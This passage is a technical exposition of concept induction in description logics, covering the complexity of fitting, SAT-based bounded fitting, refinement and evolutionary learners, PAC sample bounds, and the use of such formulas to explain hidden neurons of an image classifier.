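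| Language | Does any formula fit? | Does one of size at most k fit? | Which fits best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions of labels and negated labels | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| FL₀ (AND and ∀) | NP-hard | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| EL | ExpTime-complete | NP-complete | ExpTime-hard |
| ALC, up to ALCQI with numeric comparisons | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |

A size bound thus makes the problem easier in EL and harder in ALC. In EL, the only known general limit on the size of the smallest fitting formula is doubly exponential, and a bound k lets the program skip formulas that large. In ALC, the polynomial algorithm depends on being allowed to return very large formulas.

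### Bounded fitting

People who want explanations need short formulas, so they have to solve the size-bounded problem. To do this directly, ten Cate and colleagues proposed *bounded fitting*, in which a program looks for a fitting formula of size 1, then of size 2, and so on, and stops as soon as it finds one. If any fitting formula exists, the program finds one of minimal size, which is why the method generalizes well.

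Because each round is a problem in NP, the program can translate it into Boolean logic and pass it to a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a Boolean sentence true. SAT solvers take exponential time in the worst case but are often fast in practice. The translation describes an unknown syntax tree with k nodes. Here is a solution for the five scenes with k = 5, once every dog and cat has the label Animal:

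| Node | Content | Children | Things of which it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∃contains | 2 | p1, p2 |
| 2 | AND | 3 and 4 | the dog in p1, the cat in p2 |
| 3 | Animal | none | all dogs and cats |
| 4 | ∃on | 5 | the dog in p1, the cat in p2, the cushion in n3 |
| 5 | Sofa | none | all sofas |

The solver has a true-or-false variable for every possible entry, such as "node 2 is AND", "the only child of node 1 is node 2" or "node 4 is true of the cushion in n3". Boolean conditions connect the variables. For example, if node 1 is ∃contains with child 2, and node 1 is true of p1, then node 2 must be true of the dog or the sofa in p1. The last conditions require node 1 to be true of p1 and p2 and false of n1, n2 and n3. If the solver finds values that meet all the conditions, the program reads the formula from them, here ∃contains.(Animal AND ∃on.Sofa). If no such values exist, no formula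 of size 5 fits.

In EL, rounds 1 to 4 fail and round 5 returns this formula. In ALC, the search already succeeds in round 4 with

∀contains.(Animal OR Sofa),

One formula means "everything in the scene is an animal or a sofa". Both formulas fit the five scenes, but they give different results for a scene with a dog on a sofa and a rug on the floor. The richer language needs fewer rounds here, and its formula omits the animal's position.

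A naive encoding can get very large. For Carcinogenesis, a dataset of 19,221 things and 133 labels, the label conditions alone take more than 10 million clauses at size 4. But only 105 different combinations of labels occur in the data, so *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* adds variables for the combinations and needs about 210,000 clauses. The encoding also allows many numberings of the nodes for the same formula, and a solver can waste time on each, so extra conditions exclude most of the duplicates. With both improvements, the program found fitting formulas about twice as fast in one set of 25 tasks.

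Counting and numeric comparisons need a further restriction, because there are infinitely many numbers to choose from. *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* allows larger numbers in "at least n" and "at most n", and more thresholds for numeric attributes, in later rounds. When no formula fits all the examples, the program can require that at least m of them be classified correctly and raise m as far as it can at each formula size.

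Bounded fitting alone can't show that no formula fits, because there is always a larger size to try. Ten Cate and colleagues suggest running it alongside a test of whether any fitting formula exists, which takes little computation in ALC.

### Searches that give up the guarantee

Most other learners work by *refinement*. They start with ⊤, which is true of everything, and make it more specific step by step. A refinement operator takes a formula and returns formulas that it strictly subsumes. For the five scenes, one path is

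⊤ → ∃contains.Animal → ∃contains.(Animal AND ∃on.⊤) → ∃contains.(Animal AND ∃on.Sofa).

The program scores the candidates on the examples and continues from the promising ones. CELOE, an algorithm in the toolkit DL-Learner, searches top-down in this way. However, a step toward the right formula may not raise the score. ∃contains.Animal classifies three of the five scenes correctly, and so does the next formula on the path, because all four animals are on something. A search that required a higher score at every step would stop at ∃contains.Animal.

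ten Cate and colleagues compared refinement with bounded fitting on formulas designed to be hard for one or the other. Their own program, SPELL, uses a SAT solver, and ELTL is DL-Learner's program for EL. In one series, the target was a chain of k roles, ∃r.∃r…∃r.⊤. In another, it was one role with k labels, ∃r.(A₁ AND … AND Aₖ). The table gives times in seconds, with a limit of 600.

| k | Chain of roles: ELTL | Chain of roles: SPELL | One role: ELTL | One role: SPELL |
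|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | under 1 | 1 | under 1 |
| 8 | 1 | under 1 | 20 | under 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 26 | over 600 | under 1 |
| 18 | 1 | over 600 | over 600 | under 1 |

The number of quantifiers matters most for SPELL, while the number of formulas between ⊤ and the target matters most for refinement. Many formulas can lie in between. For example, ∃r.A AND ∃r.B lies strictly between ∃r.A and ∃r.(A AND B). With k labels under one role, the path of smallest steps has length 2ᵏ, and adding a second role in front raises the length to 2^(2ᵏ).

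Refinement also tends to generate candidates from the ontology and makes little use of the data. Heindorf, Blübaum and colleagues (2021), in *EvoLearner*, point out that a person in DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, can have over 100 properties, most of which rarely appear in the data. Their program therefore starts from the positive examples, taking a short random walk from an example and turning the walk into a formula. A walk from p1 to its dog and on to the sofa could give ∃contains.∃on.Sofa. The program then evolves a population of these formulas by exchanging parts between pairs, making random changes, and keeping the formulas with the best scores. For numeric attributes, it picks the thresholds that best separate positive from negative examples.

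EvoLearner did significantly better than CELOE and two other learners on seven of nine standard datasets. It is incomplete, so it may miss a formula that fits, and the formula it returns may not be the shortest.

Sheer running time led to a different compromise. DL-Learner calls a description-logic reasoner for every candidate it tests. Sarker and Hitzler (2018), in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, had wanted to explain the hidden neurons of a network, which required thousands of runs, and a single run could take over two hours. Their algorithm, ECII, calls the reasoner once to work out which labels apply to each thing, then uses only fast set operations. It also restricts the shape of the result. Apart from a label for the example itself, a formula has one part for each role, of the form

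∃r.((B₁ AND NOT (D₁ OR D₂)) OR (B₂ AND NOT D₃) OR …),

with small default limits on the number of labels and alternatives. The program builds these pieces separately and keeps the 50 best at each stage.

ECII can be several orders of magnitude faster than DL-Learner, but it isn't guaranteed to find a fitting formula. It also expects every object to be linked directly to its example, with no relations among the objects. The dog's position in p1 is two steps from the scene, so someone would first have to record it as a label, such as OnSofa. The formula ∃contains.(OnSofa AND NOT Cushion) would then fit the five scenes.

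According to *Semantics-Aware Caching for Concept Learning* (2026), most learners still use heuristic search with refinement operators, and calling a reasoner to find the individuals that satisfy each candidate remains one of the main bottlenecks.

SAT-based search compares well with these methods on tasks that have an exact answer. On 45 tasks about family relations from the knowledge base YAGO, the ALC program found a fitting formula for every task, and did so faster than CELOE or EvoLearner. SParCEL, a learner that combines many partial descriptions, solved more tasks under short time limits but never solved five of them. On 120 tasks that require counting, with five minutes per task for each program, the ALCQ program was consistently more accurate than EvoLearner and TDL, a learner based on decision trees.

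### What extra operators cost in practice

Size-bounded fitting is NP-complete for ALC and for all its extensions up to ALCQI with numeric comparisons, so the complexity class gives no hint of how much an operator adds to the running time. *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* reports times for a search up to size 8 on standard benchmark datasets, in seconds:

| Language | Mammographic (975 things) | Hepatitis (6,812 things) | Lymphography (148 things) |
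|---|---|---|---|
| ALC | 10 | 37 | 19 |
| ALC with numeric comparisons | 17 | 936 | 20 |
| ALCQ with numeric comparisons | 19 | 3,669 | 19 |
| ALCQI with numeric comparisons | 61 | 9,063 | 19 |

On Hepatitis, the richest language took about 245 times as long as ALC. On Lymphography, the choice of language made almost no difference to the running time, probably because that dataset contains little that the additional operators apply to.

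These times don't include an optimization that favors small languages. Before the search, the program can merge things that the language can't distinguish. In ALC, the 6,812 things in Hepatitis shrink to 9, and the search takes 1.6 seconds instead of 37. With numeric comparisons added, 3,720 things remain, and the time falls only from 936 to 502 seconds. With counting and inverse roles added as well, the program can't merge anything.

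More expressivity can also save time. The next table shows training accuracy and the program's running time in seconds as the limit on thresholds for numeric attributes increases. A limit of 1,000 covers every value in the data.

| Thresholds | Mutagenesis | Suramin | Mammographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 in 13 s | 0.82 in 9.7 s | 0.79 in 5.6 s |
| 5 | 1.00 in 2 s | 0.82 in 14.2 s | 0.84 in 24.2 s |
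| 20 | 1.00 in 0.3 s | 0.88 in 16.9 s | 0.84 in 15.8 s |
| 1,000 | 1.00 in 0.6 s | 0.94 in 16.9 s | 0.84 in 47.9 s |

The contrast between Mutagenesis and the other datasets is clear and follows from how bounded fitting works. Small differences in running time mean little, because a solver's running time varies unpredictably. Every new threshold gives the solver more to consider in each round. If it also makes a short perfect formula possible, the search ends before it reaches the larger sizes, where most of the work is. On Mammographic, no threshold led to a perfect fit, so the program had to search all the sizes with a larger vocabulary.

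### Ontologies in an open world

All these results, except those for EL with an ontology, treat the data as complete. In an open world, where facts may be missing from the data, a negative example can be interpreted in two ways. A formula *weakly separates* the examples if it follows from the data and the ontology for every positive example and for no negative one. It *strongly separates* them if its negation also follows for every negative example. The formula "a scene with an animal on a sofa" can weakly separate p1 from n1 because it doesn't follow from the data for n1. But the data doesn't rule out an unrecorded cat on n1's empty sofa, so without further background knowledge the formula doesn't strongly separate them.

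A researcher may also want to restrict the vocabulary, for example to exclude labels that users wouldn't understand. This can make separation much harder. Suppose the ontology states that every playground photo contains something red and something that isn't red. One photo has the label Playground, and the only recorded fact about another is that it contains some object. The label is enough to weakly separate the photos. If only the role "contains" is available, they differ just in that the playground photo must contain at least two objects, which ALC can't express even with inverse roles.

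The table shows the complexity of deciding whether a separating formula exists. ALCI is ALC with inverse roles. The *guarded fragment* is a larger part of first-order logic, in which every quantifier ranges only over things that some relation links together. In each row, the ontology and the formula use the same language.

| Language | Weak, any vocabulary | Weak, restricted vocabulary | Strong, any vocabulary | Strong, restricted vocabulary |
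|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCI | NExpTime-complete | 2ExpTime-complete | ExpTime-complete | 2ExpTime-complete |
| Guarded fragment | 2ExpTime-complete | undecidable | 2ExpTime-complete | 3ExpTime-complete |

NExpTime is the counterpart of NP for exponential time, and 2ExpTime and 3ExpTime stand for doubly and triply exponential time. *Logical Separability of Incomplete Data under Ontologies* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2020) gives the results for an unrestricted vocabulary, and *Separating Positive and Negative Data Examples by Concepts and Formulas* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2020) gives those for a restricted one. The result for weak separation in ALCI with a restricted vocabulary applies when the formula may also use new helper labels. *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2021) shows that weak separation with a restricted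 vocabulary is 3ExpTime-complete for ALCO, which extends ALC only with names for individual things. Where the problem is undecidable, no learner can both find a separating formula whenever one exists and always stop.

Adding operators can also make fitting easier in an open world. The existence problem for ELI, which is EL with inverse roles, is undecidable when the ontology is also in ELI, as ten Cate and colleagues note. ALCI extends ELI with OR and NOT, yet its weak separation problem is decidable. Bounding the formula's size also makes the ELI problem decidable, specifically ExpTime-complete.

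Practical systems mostly avoid these computational demands by using the ontology first to fill in missing facts and then treating the completed data as a closed world. For EL, this loses nothing. SPELL works this way, and on six tasks with a university ontology of 173 statements it found each formula in under a second, while ELTL took between 28 seconds and more than an hour. EvoLearner and ECII also call a reasoner once and then rely on the result, but their formulas can contain NOT, which makes the shortcut only approximate. A label that the reasoner can't prove counts as false even though it might be true.

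## How the choice of language biases the result

Many formulas can fit the same examples, so a learner needs some other basis for choosing between them. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this *bias*, which he defined, in a passage Gordon and desJardins quote, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. He didn't mean the word as a criticism. He argued that a learner with no bias can't generalize, and the five scenes show why.

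The scenes originally had five labels: Dog, Cat, Sofa, Rug and Cushion. These allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the five scenes cover five of them. A Boolean formula that fits the data can be true or false of each of the other 27 in any pattern, so 2²⁷ formulas with different meanings fit, about 134 million. Exactly half of these are true of any given combination that isn't in the data, such as a dog, a cat and a sofa, because each formula has a counterpart that differs only on that combination. A learner with no preference among the fitting formulas therefore has no basis for a prediction about it.

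The choice of operators biases the result. Allowing only positive conjunctions, for example, rules out all 134 million formulas at once. The vocabulary also biases the result, since EL can fit the scenes only after someone adds Animal. Even when the language and vocabulary stay the same, the search favors some formulas over others, for example by trying short ones first.

### Accidental fits

Two of the 134 million formulas are "(Dog OR Cat) AND NOT Rug" and "Sofa AND NOT Rug AND NOT Cushion". Suppose a researcher tries a sixth scene, p3, with a dog on a sofa and a rug on the floor, and the feature is active. Since p3 has the same labels as n1, where the feature is inactive, the result refutes both formulas and every other Boolean formula that fits the first five scenes. The relational formula ∃contains.(Animal AND ∃on.Sofa) is true of p3, so it still fits.

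More expressivity would not have prevented the mistake. In ALC, the search for the shortest formula stopped at ∀contains.(Animal OR Sofa), which p3 also refutes because it contains a rug, which is neither an animal nor a sofa. EL did better on the five scenes because it can't express that formula, but this was partly luck. If the feature did respond to scenes containing only animals and sofas, EL would have led to the wrong description.

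With p3 among the examples, no ALC formula of size 4 fits any more, and the relational formula is among the shortest that do. But this depends on the label Animal. Without it, the version with (Dog OR Cat) has size 7, and a search for the shortest formula would prefer one of size 6, such as

∃contains.(NOT Cushion AND ∃on.Sofa),

which means "something other than a cushion is on a sofa". This fits all six scenes, but it is also true of a lamp on a sofa. One missing label is enough to change the description from animals to anything but cushions.

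### How many examples are enough

*Probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, can be used to calculate how much data a given hypothesis space requires. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes a setting in which examples come independently from an unknown probability distribution and the correct formula belongs to a known class. A formula's error is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same distribution. The learner must return a formula with error at most ε, but may fail with probability at most δ because a sample can be unrepresentative by chance.

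For a finite hypothesis space H, the calculation takes three steps:

1. If a formula has error above ε, the probability that it classifies one random example correctly is less than 1 − ε. The probability that it fits m independent examples is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| such formulas, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
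3. This is at most δ whenever m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, any formula in H that fits them is good enough, no matter how the learner finds it. The table shows the result for ε = δ = 0.05.

| Hypothesis space | Number of formulas | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| One formula, chosen in advance | 1 | 60 |
| Conjunctions of one to three of 1,198 labels | 287 million | 450 |
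| The same labels, up to three, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT | 15 billion | 530 |
| ALC formulas up to size 5 with 1,198 labels and two roles | under 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 770 |
| Conjunctions of any length, with negated labels allowed | 3¹¹⁹⁸ | 26,400 |
| All Boolean functions of 20 labels | 2 to the power 2²⁰ | 14.5 million |

For the second row, the number of conjunctions is 1,198 + 717,003 + 285,845,196 = 286,563,397. Its logarithm is 19.47 and ln 20 is 3.00, so the bound is 22.47 / 0.05, or about 450. For the last row, ln|H| is 2²⁰ × ln 2, or about 726,818, so the bound is 14.5 million. That is nearly 14 times the number of possible label combinations, because a learner with no further bias needs examples of nearly every combination that matters.

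The bound on the number of examples depends on the logarithm of |H|, so adding operators increases it much less than it increases the number of formulas. Going from conjunctions to ALC multiplies the number of formulas by up to nine million but less than doubles the number of examples. Removing the limit on length has a much larger effect, so for a given error and confidence, short formulas in an expressive language need fewer examples than long ones in a simple language.

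These figures are too low for neurons. Neighboring pixels in an image tend to have the same labels, so a thousand pixels from one image provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones. An error of 5 percent is also useless for a feature active at 0.5 percent of positions, because a formula that is never true has an error of only 0.5 percent. Reducing the error to a tenth of that requires an ε of 0.0005, which raises the number of examples needed from 450 to about 45,000.

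The calculation also assumes that some formula in H is exactly right. If none is, as Kun (2014), in *Occam's Razor and PAC Learning*, explains, the guarantee becomes relative, and the learner can only get within ε of the best formula in H. The learner now needs every formula's error rate on the sample to be close to its true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the probability that one formula's rate is off by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding this up over H gives

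m ≥ 2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / ε².

The formula with the fewest mistakes on the sample then has a true error at most ε above the best possible. For conjunctions of up to three labels, the number of examples required rises from 450 to about 18,500. Neurons whose best formulas have an IoU around 0.1 are in this situation. A larger language may contain a better formula for such a neuron, but the learner needs more data to identify it.

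### Infinite languages

The bound doesn't apply directly to an infinite hypothesis space, such as all formulas of the form (area ≥ v). But some infinite spaces are still easy to learn. Given two objects with different areas, no formula of this form is true of the smaller and false of the larger, so these formulas can't label the objects in every possible way. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how freely a set of formulas can label examples. The formulas *shatter* a set of examples if, for every way of dividing it into positive and negative, one of the formulas fits. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set they shatter. It is 1 for (area ≥ v) and 2²⁰ for all Boolean functions of 20 labels. For a finite space H, it is at most log₂|H|.

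Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues brought the VC dimension into PAC learning in the 1980s. *The Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) restates the well-known result that a finite sample is enough for every choice of ε and δ exactly when the VC dimension is finite. ALC has infinite VC dimension because its formulas can separate any number of things in any way, as long as no two are bisimilar. No single sample size therefore works for all of ALC, and the size has to depend on the length of the correct formula.

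An *Occam algorithm* uses this dependence. Suppose that the algorithm receives m examples, the vocabulary has v names, and some formula of size at most s fits the examples. The algorithm is an Occam algorithm if the set of formulas it could return in such cases has VC dimension at most p(s, v) · m^α, where p is a polynomial and α is less than 1. This bound grows more slowly than the number of examples, so enough examples will rule out accidental fits. Blumer and colleagues proved that every Occam algorithm is a PAC learner.

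Bounded fitting is the simplest case, because it never returns a formula longer than the correct one. Ten Cate and colleagues show that its sample size grows in proportion to the size of the correct formula but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary, so doubling the number of labels adds only a modest number of examples. As a partial converse, an Occam algorithm can learn any PAC-learnable class that allows its formulas to have a finite list of exceptions. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) closes a gap in this result by removing the dependence of the formula's length on δ. According to ten Cate and colleagues, the assumptions of the converse don't hold for EL, so a learner for EL could generalize well without being an Occam algorithm.

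A preference for short formulas can fail if the vocabulary comes from the data. For example, one way to handle numeric attributes is to add a label for every value that occurs. *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* proves that bounded fitting then loses its guarantee. The trouble comes from formulas such as

∃contains.((area ≥ 7) AND (area ≤ 7)),

The formula "the scene contains an object of area exactly 7" can be made to pick out any subset of a suitably built set of scenes by changing the number. For example, three scenes have eight possible subsets, which we can number from 1 to 8. If each scene contains one object for every subset it belongs to, with the subset's number as the object's area, then putting a subset's number in the formula picks out that subset. The same construction works for any number of scenes, and the formula always has size 4. It is this short only because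 the number contains all the information about which scenes are positive.

The guarantee holds again if every attribute has a bounded number of values or every object has a bounded number of successors. For counting, it holds if the largest permitted number grows with the formula's size, at least linearly and at most exponentially in a polynomial of that size.

### When a larger language makes learning easier

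Learning with a larger hypothesis space takes more data but can take much less computation. A *3-term DNF* is an OR of three conjunctions of labels and negated labels, such as "(Cat AND Sofa) OR (Dog AND Rug) OR Lamp". Pitt and Valiant (1988) proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these formulas if it must return a 3-term DNF, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

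The reason is a connection to graph coloring, the NP-complete problem of assigning one of three colors to each point in a graph so that no line joins two points of the same color. To turn this into a learning problem, we treat each point as a label. Each point gives a positive example that has every label except its own, and each line gives a negative example that has every label except those of its two ends.

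Take four points, Dog, Cat, Sofa and Rug, with lines between Dog and Cat, Dog and Sofa, Cat and Sofa, and Sofa and Rug. One valid coloring makes Dog and Rug red, Cat green and Sofa blue. For each color, write a conjunction of all the labels that don't have it:

(Cat AND Sofa) OR (Dog AND Sofa AND Rug) OR (Dog AND Cat AND Rug).

Every positive example satisfies the conjunction for the color of its missing label. A negative example could satisfy a conjunction only if both its missing labels had the same color, which a valid coloring rules out, so the formula fits the examples. Conversely, any 3-term DNF that fits the examples gives a valid coloring. If the examples are equally likely and the permitted error is small enough, a learner has to classify all of them correctly, so a fast learner would also be a fast method for coloring graphs.

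The task becomes easy if the learner may return a *3-CNF*, an AND of any number of clauses, each an OR of at most three labels or negated labels. By the distributive law, every 3-term DNF is equivalent to a 3-CNF with one clause for each way of choosing one member from each conjunction. The first conjunction above has two members and the others have three, so this gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 clauses, some of them redundant. To learn a 3-CNF, a program lists every possible clause and deletes any that are false for some positive example. With 20 labels, it has only 10,700 clauses to check.

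There are at most 3⁶⁰ different 3-term DNFs over 20 labels, so by the finite-class bound about 1,400 examples are enough at ε = δ = 0.05. There are up to 2¹⁰⁷⁰⁰ possible 3-CNFs, for which the same bound gives about 148,000 examples. The larger language makes the computation feasible, but the bound then requires about a hundred times as many examples.

Pitt and Valiant distinguish the class that the correct formula may come from from the class that the learner may answer in. Enlarging the first makes learning harder, while enlarging the second makes it easier. Allowing a few more terms in the answer may not be enough, though, since Pitt and Valiant show that 4-term DNFs remain hard to learn even if the answer may have five terms. Changing the shape of the formula does help in such cases.

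A 3-CNF with thousands of clauses may predict a feature's activations well, but nobody could read it, so it would be a poor explanation. Converting it into three conjunctions would bring back the original problem.

### Which fitting formula the program returns

Logicians have natural ways to choose among fitting formulas other than by length. A program could choose a *most specific* formula, which can't be narrowed and still fit, or a *most general* one, which can't be broadened and still fit. It could also minimize *quantifier depth*, the number of quantifiers nested inside one another. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* proves that these three methods generally don't allow learning from polynomially many examples. The result covers every part of ALC that has a quantifier and at least one of AND and OR.

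The argument is easiest to follow for quantifier depth. Suppose a feature is active whenever a thing starts a chain of 31 steps along the role t, and all the silent examples start a chain of only 30. Each example also starts an irrelevant chain of 30 steps, with each step chosen at random from r and s, which gives about a billion possible sequences. A sample of a thousand examples will almost never contain two with the same sequence, so a program can fit the sample by joining the r-and-s sequences of all the active examples with OR. This formula has depth 30, while the correct one has depth 31, so a program that minimizes depth will never return the correct formula. No formula of depth 30 can distinguish an active example from a silent one with the same sequence, so whatever the program returns is wrong half the time on new examples.

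The most specific formula fails because it includes every property the positive examples share, even by coincidence. In EL, the direct product of the positive examples gives this formula. The most general formula is too broad because it excludes little beyond the negative examples in the sample.

There are two exceptions. For most specific formulas, the exception is the language with only ∃ and OR, where a formula amounts to an OR of chains such as ∃r.∃s.A. Removing an unnecessary chain makes the formula both shorter and more specific, so the shortest fitting formula is also a most specific one, and bounded fitting returns it. For most general formulas, the exception is FL₀, which has only ∀ and AND. Removing an unnecessary part of an AND makes the formula shorter and more general. There is no exception for minimal depth.

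Even the size of the steps in a search can affect how many examples it needs. Ten Cate and colleagues compared two refinement searches for EL. At each step, the first considers every more specific formula up to about twice the current size. The second uses the same size limit but considers only the nearest ones, with no other formula in between. Both always find a fitting formula if one exists. The first can learn from polynomially many examples, but the second can't because its small steps always lead to a most general formula when there is one. Practical programs add heuristics that make this kind of analysis difficult, so the result doesn't settle whether a tool such as DL-Learner has such a guarantee.

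### Overfitting on real data

The polynomial-time method for finding a best-fitting ALCQ formula shows the danger of searching without a preference for short formulas. Under standard assumptions, it can't be a sample-efficient PAC learner. If it were, it would also be a fast learner for Boolean formulas, and *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* notes that such a learner could be used to invert RSA encryption in polynomial time.

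*Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* tested the method with tenfold cross-validation, which divides the examples into ten parts and uses each part to test the formula learned from the other nine. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Each cell below gives the average size of the formulas, then their average F1 on the test examples.

| Dataset | Best fit | Bounded fitting | EvoLearner | TDL |
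|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | 4,716; 0.56 | 6; 0.73 | 5.5; 0.71 | 880; 0.62 |
| Hepatitis | 53,270; 0.53 | 5; 0.81 | 4.5; 0.77 | 1,437; 0.83 |
| Lymphography | 331; 0.74 | 10; 0.83 | 17; 0.84 | 112; 0.82 |
| Mammographic | 1,925; 0.76 | 9; 0.81 | 3; 0.78 | 5,781; 0.69 |
| Premierleague | 23; 1.00 | 2; 0.97 | 5; 1.00 | 298; 0.47 |
| Pyrimidine | 61; 0.90 | 6; 0.95 | 6; 0.91 | 16; 0.82 |

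On Hepatitis, the best-fit method returned formulas of size 53,270 with an F1 of 0.53 (an IoU of about 0.36), while bounded fitting returned formulas of size 5 with an F1 of 0.81 (an IoU of about 0.68). Both methods used the same language and data, so the difference comes from how they choose a formula. But on Premierleague, where its formulas were fairly short, the best-fit method classified every test example correctly. Bounded fitting's result on Carcinogenesis is less impressive than it looks, because the formula ⊤, which is true of everything, already scores 0.71.

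TDL, the learner based on decision trees, shows that long formulas don't always overfit. Its formulas for Hepatitis had an average size of 1,437 but scored 0.83, slightly above bounded fitting, though the difference is well within the variation between test parts. One possible explanation is that overfitting depends on how many formulas a program could have returned, and a fairly inflexible program can still return a long one. TDL also couldn't use numeric attributes, which limited its vocabulary. Nobody has tested these explanations on this dataset, and on Mammographic TDL had both the longest formulas and the lowest score. Length is therefore a warning sign, but only a test on new examples can show whether a formula overfits.

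Another experiment suggests that far fewer examples than the bounds require can be enough. Ten Cate and colleagues trained SPELL, their bounded-fitting program for EL, on small samples from the knowledge base YAGO. Its median accuracy on new examples was 0.80 after 5 training examples, 0.86 after 25 and 0.98 after 45. ELTL, the refinement program without a known guarantee, did almost as well, with 0.77, 0.86 and 0.96. Ten Cate and colleagues suggest that ELTL's heuristics also favor short formulas. The tasks favored both programs because a fitting EL formula always existed, which is almost never the case in earlier benchmarks that use more expressive languages.

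### Vocabulary and probing dataset

A restrictive vocabulary can exclude the right description before the search begins. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, observed that a concept may be impossible to describe, and therefore to learn, if the language is fixed and unsuitable. They proposed that the learner extend its own language when this happens. Researchers who explain neurons extend the language by hand. For example, La Rosa and Gilpin added labels for shops after seeing a formula full of brand names.

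Such additions increase the number of examples needed, because the researcher chose the new label after looking at the data. If any of 1,000 labels could have been added, the number of possible results is up to 1,000 times as large, and the finite-class bound goes up by ln(1,000) / 0.05, or about 140 examples. That increase is manageable, but in practice nobody knows how many labels the researcher would have considered. Testing the final formula on fresh data avoids the problem. By the first row of the earlier table, 60 new examples without a mistake are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a formula's error is at most 5 percent. For a rare feature, it is better to draw 60 inputs from the activation set to test recall and another 60 from the formula's extension to test precision.

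Testing a formula on new examples from the same source can't reveal errors on cases that the source leaves out. Servedio points out that PAC learning measures error on the distribution that supplied the training examples, and illustrates the problem with an animal that learns which plants are edible in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Suppose that only one photo in a thousand shows an animal on a sofa with a rug on the floor. If "(Dog OR Cat) AND NOT Rug" is wrong only about those photos, its error is 0.1 percent, so it easily counts as approximately correct. Another 60 photos from the same collection would probably include none that refute it. But in a furniture catalog, where most sofas stand on rugs, the formula would miss most of the scenes that activate the feature.

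The two formulas about ball pits and dining rooms are an extreme case. Broden has no ball pits in dining rooms, so resampling from it could never distinguish the formulas. To learn which is right, a researcher has to find or create an image on which they differ, as with the sixth scene.

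## Description-logic explanations of hidden neurons in practice

Learning a description-logic formula from positive and negative examples is also called *concept induction*. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) applied it to the hidden neurons of an image model in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*. The group has since extended the study several times, most fully in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026). Description logics can express relations and counts, which Boolean formulas can't, but the published formulas contain hardly any of these extra operators, so this work provides little evidence of their value.

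### From activations to a confirmed label

The network is a ResNet50V2 that sorts images from the ADE20K dataset into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, kitchens and highways, with 86 percent accuracy. The researchers studied its last hidden layer, which has 64 neurons. Fourteen of these never activated on any of 1,370 images. For each of the other 50, the procedure has four steps:

1. Find the neuron's highest activation. Images that reach at least 80 percent of it are positive examples, images at or below 20 percent are negative, and the rest drop out.
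2. Connect the images to an ontology, a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. A program matches the name of each annotated object to a class with exactly the same name.
3. Run ECII, the fast heuristic learner, and keep its best formula.
4. Search Google Images for the words in the formula and run the new images through the network.

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) use neuron 1 as an example in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*. Its highest activation was 10.90, so positive images had to reach 80 percent of that (8.72) and negative ones could not exceed 20 percent (2.18). ECII returned the label "cross walk". Of 186 new images found with those words, 165 (88.7 percent) activated the neuron, compared with 28.9 percent of the images found for other labels. The researchers count a label as confirmed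 if at least 80 percent of its new images activate the neuron, a cut-off they call ad hoc. Labels for 20 neurons met it.

A fifth of the new images were held out for a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the activations and checks whether those from one group of images tend to rank higher. Neuron 1 had a median activation of 4.13 on the crosswalk images and 0 on the others. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed at p < 0.05. The exception was "building", whose neuron was active on 81 percent of building images and 73 percent of the rest.

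Confirmation is a weaker standard than it appears. The captions of the published tables define "activating" as exceeding 80 percent of the maximum, but neuron 1's median of 4.13 is far below 8.72, so the percentages must count any activation above zero. This means that activations of any strength count toward confirming a formula derived from only the strongest ones. Confirmation also doesn't depend on how often the neuron is active on other images. "Central reservation", the strip that divides a highway, counts as confirmed for neuron 43 because 95.5 percent of its images activate the neuron, but 85.0 percent of all other images activate it too.

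ECII's coverage score, the share of examples that a formula classifies correctly, did not help predict which labels would be confirmed. Coverage was above 0.96 for every neuron and averaged about 0.99 for both the confirmed labels and the others. "Paper towels AND jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of its 87 new images activated the neuron. Coverage is probably uninformative because few images come near a neuron's maximum activation, so the negative examples dominate the score and a formula that is true of almost nothing scores well.

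### Error margins

Dalal and colleagues later measured how often each neuron exceeds higher thresholds on images without its label. For neuron 1, the share of such images falls from 28.2 percent for any activation to 6.8 percent above a fifth of the maximum and 0.5 percent above three fifths. They call these shares error margins and read them as the chance that a detection is wrong. For neuron 62 and "buffet", the margin is 12.4 percent above a fifth of the maximum, so they conclude that such an activation is wrong in at most about 12 percent of cases.

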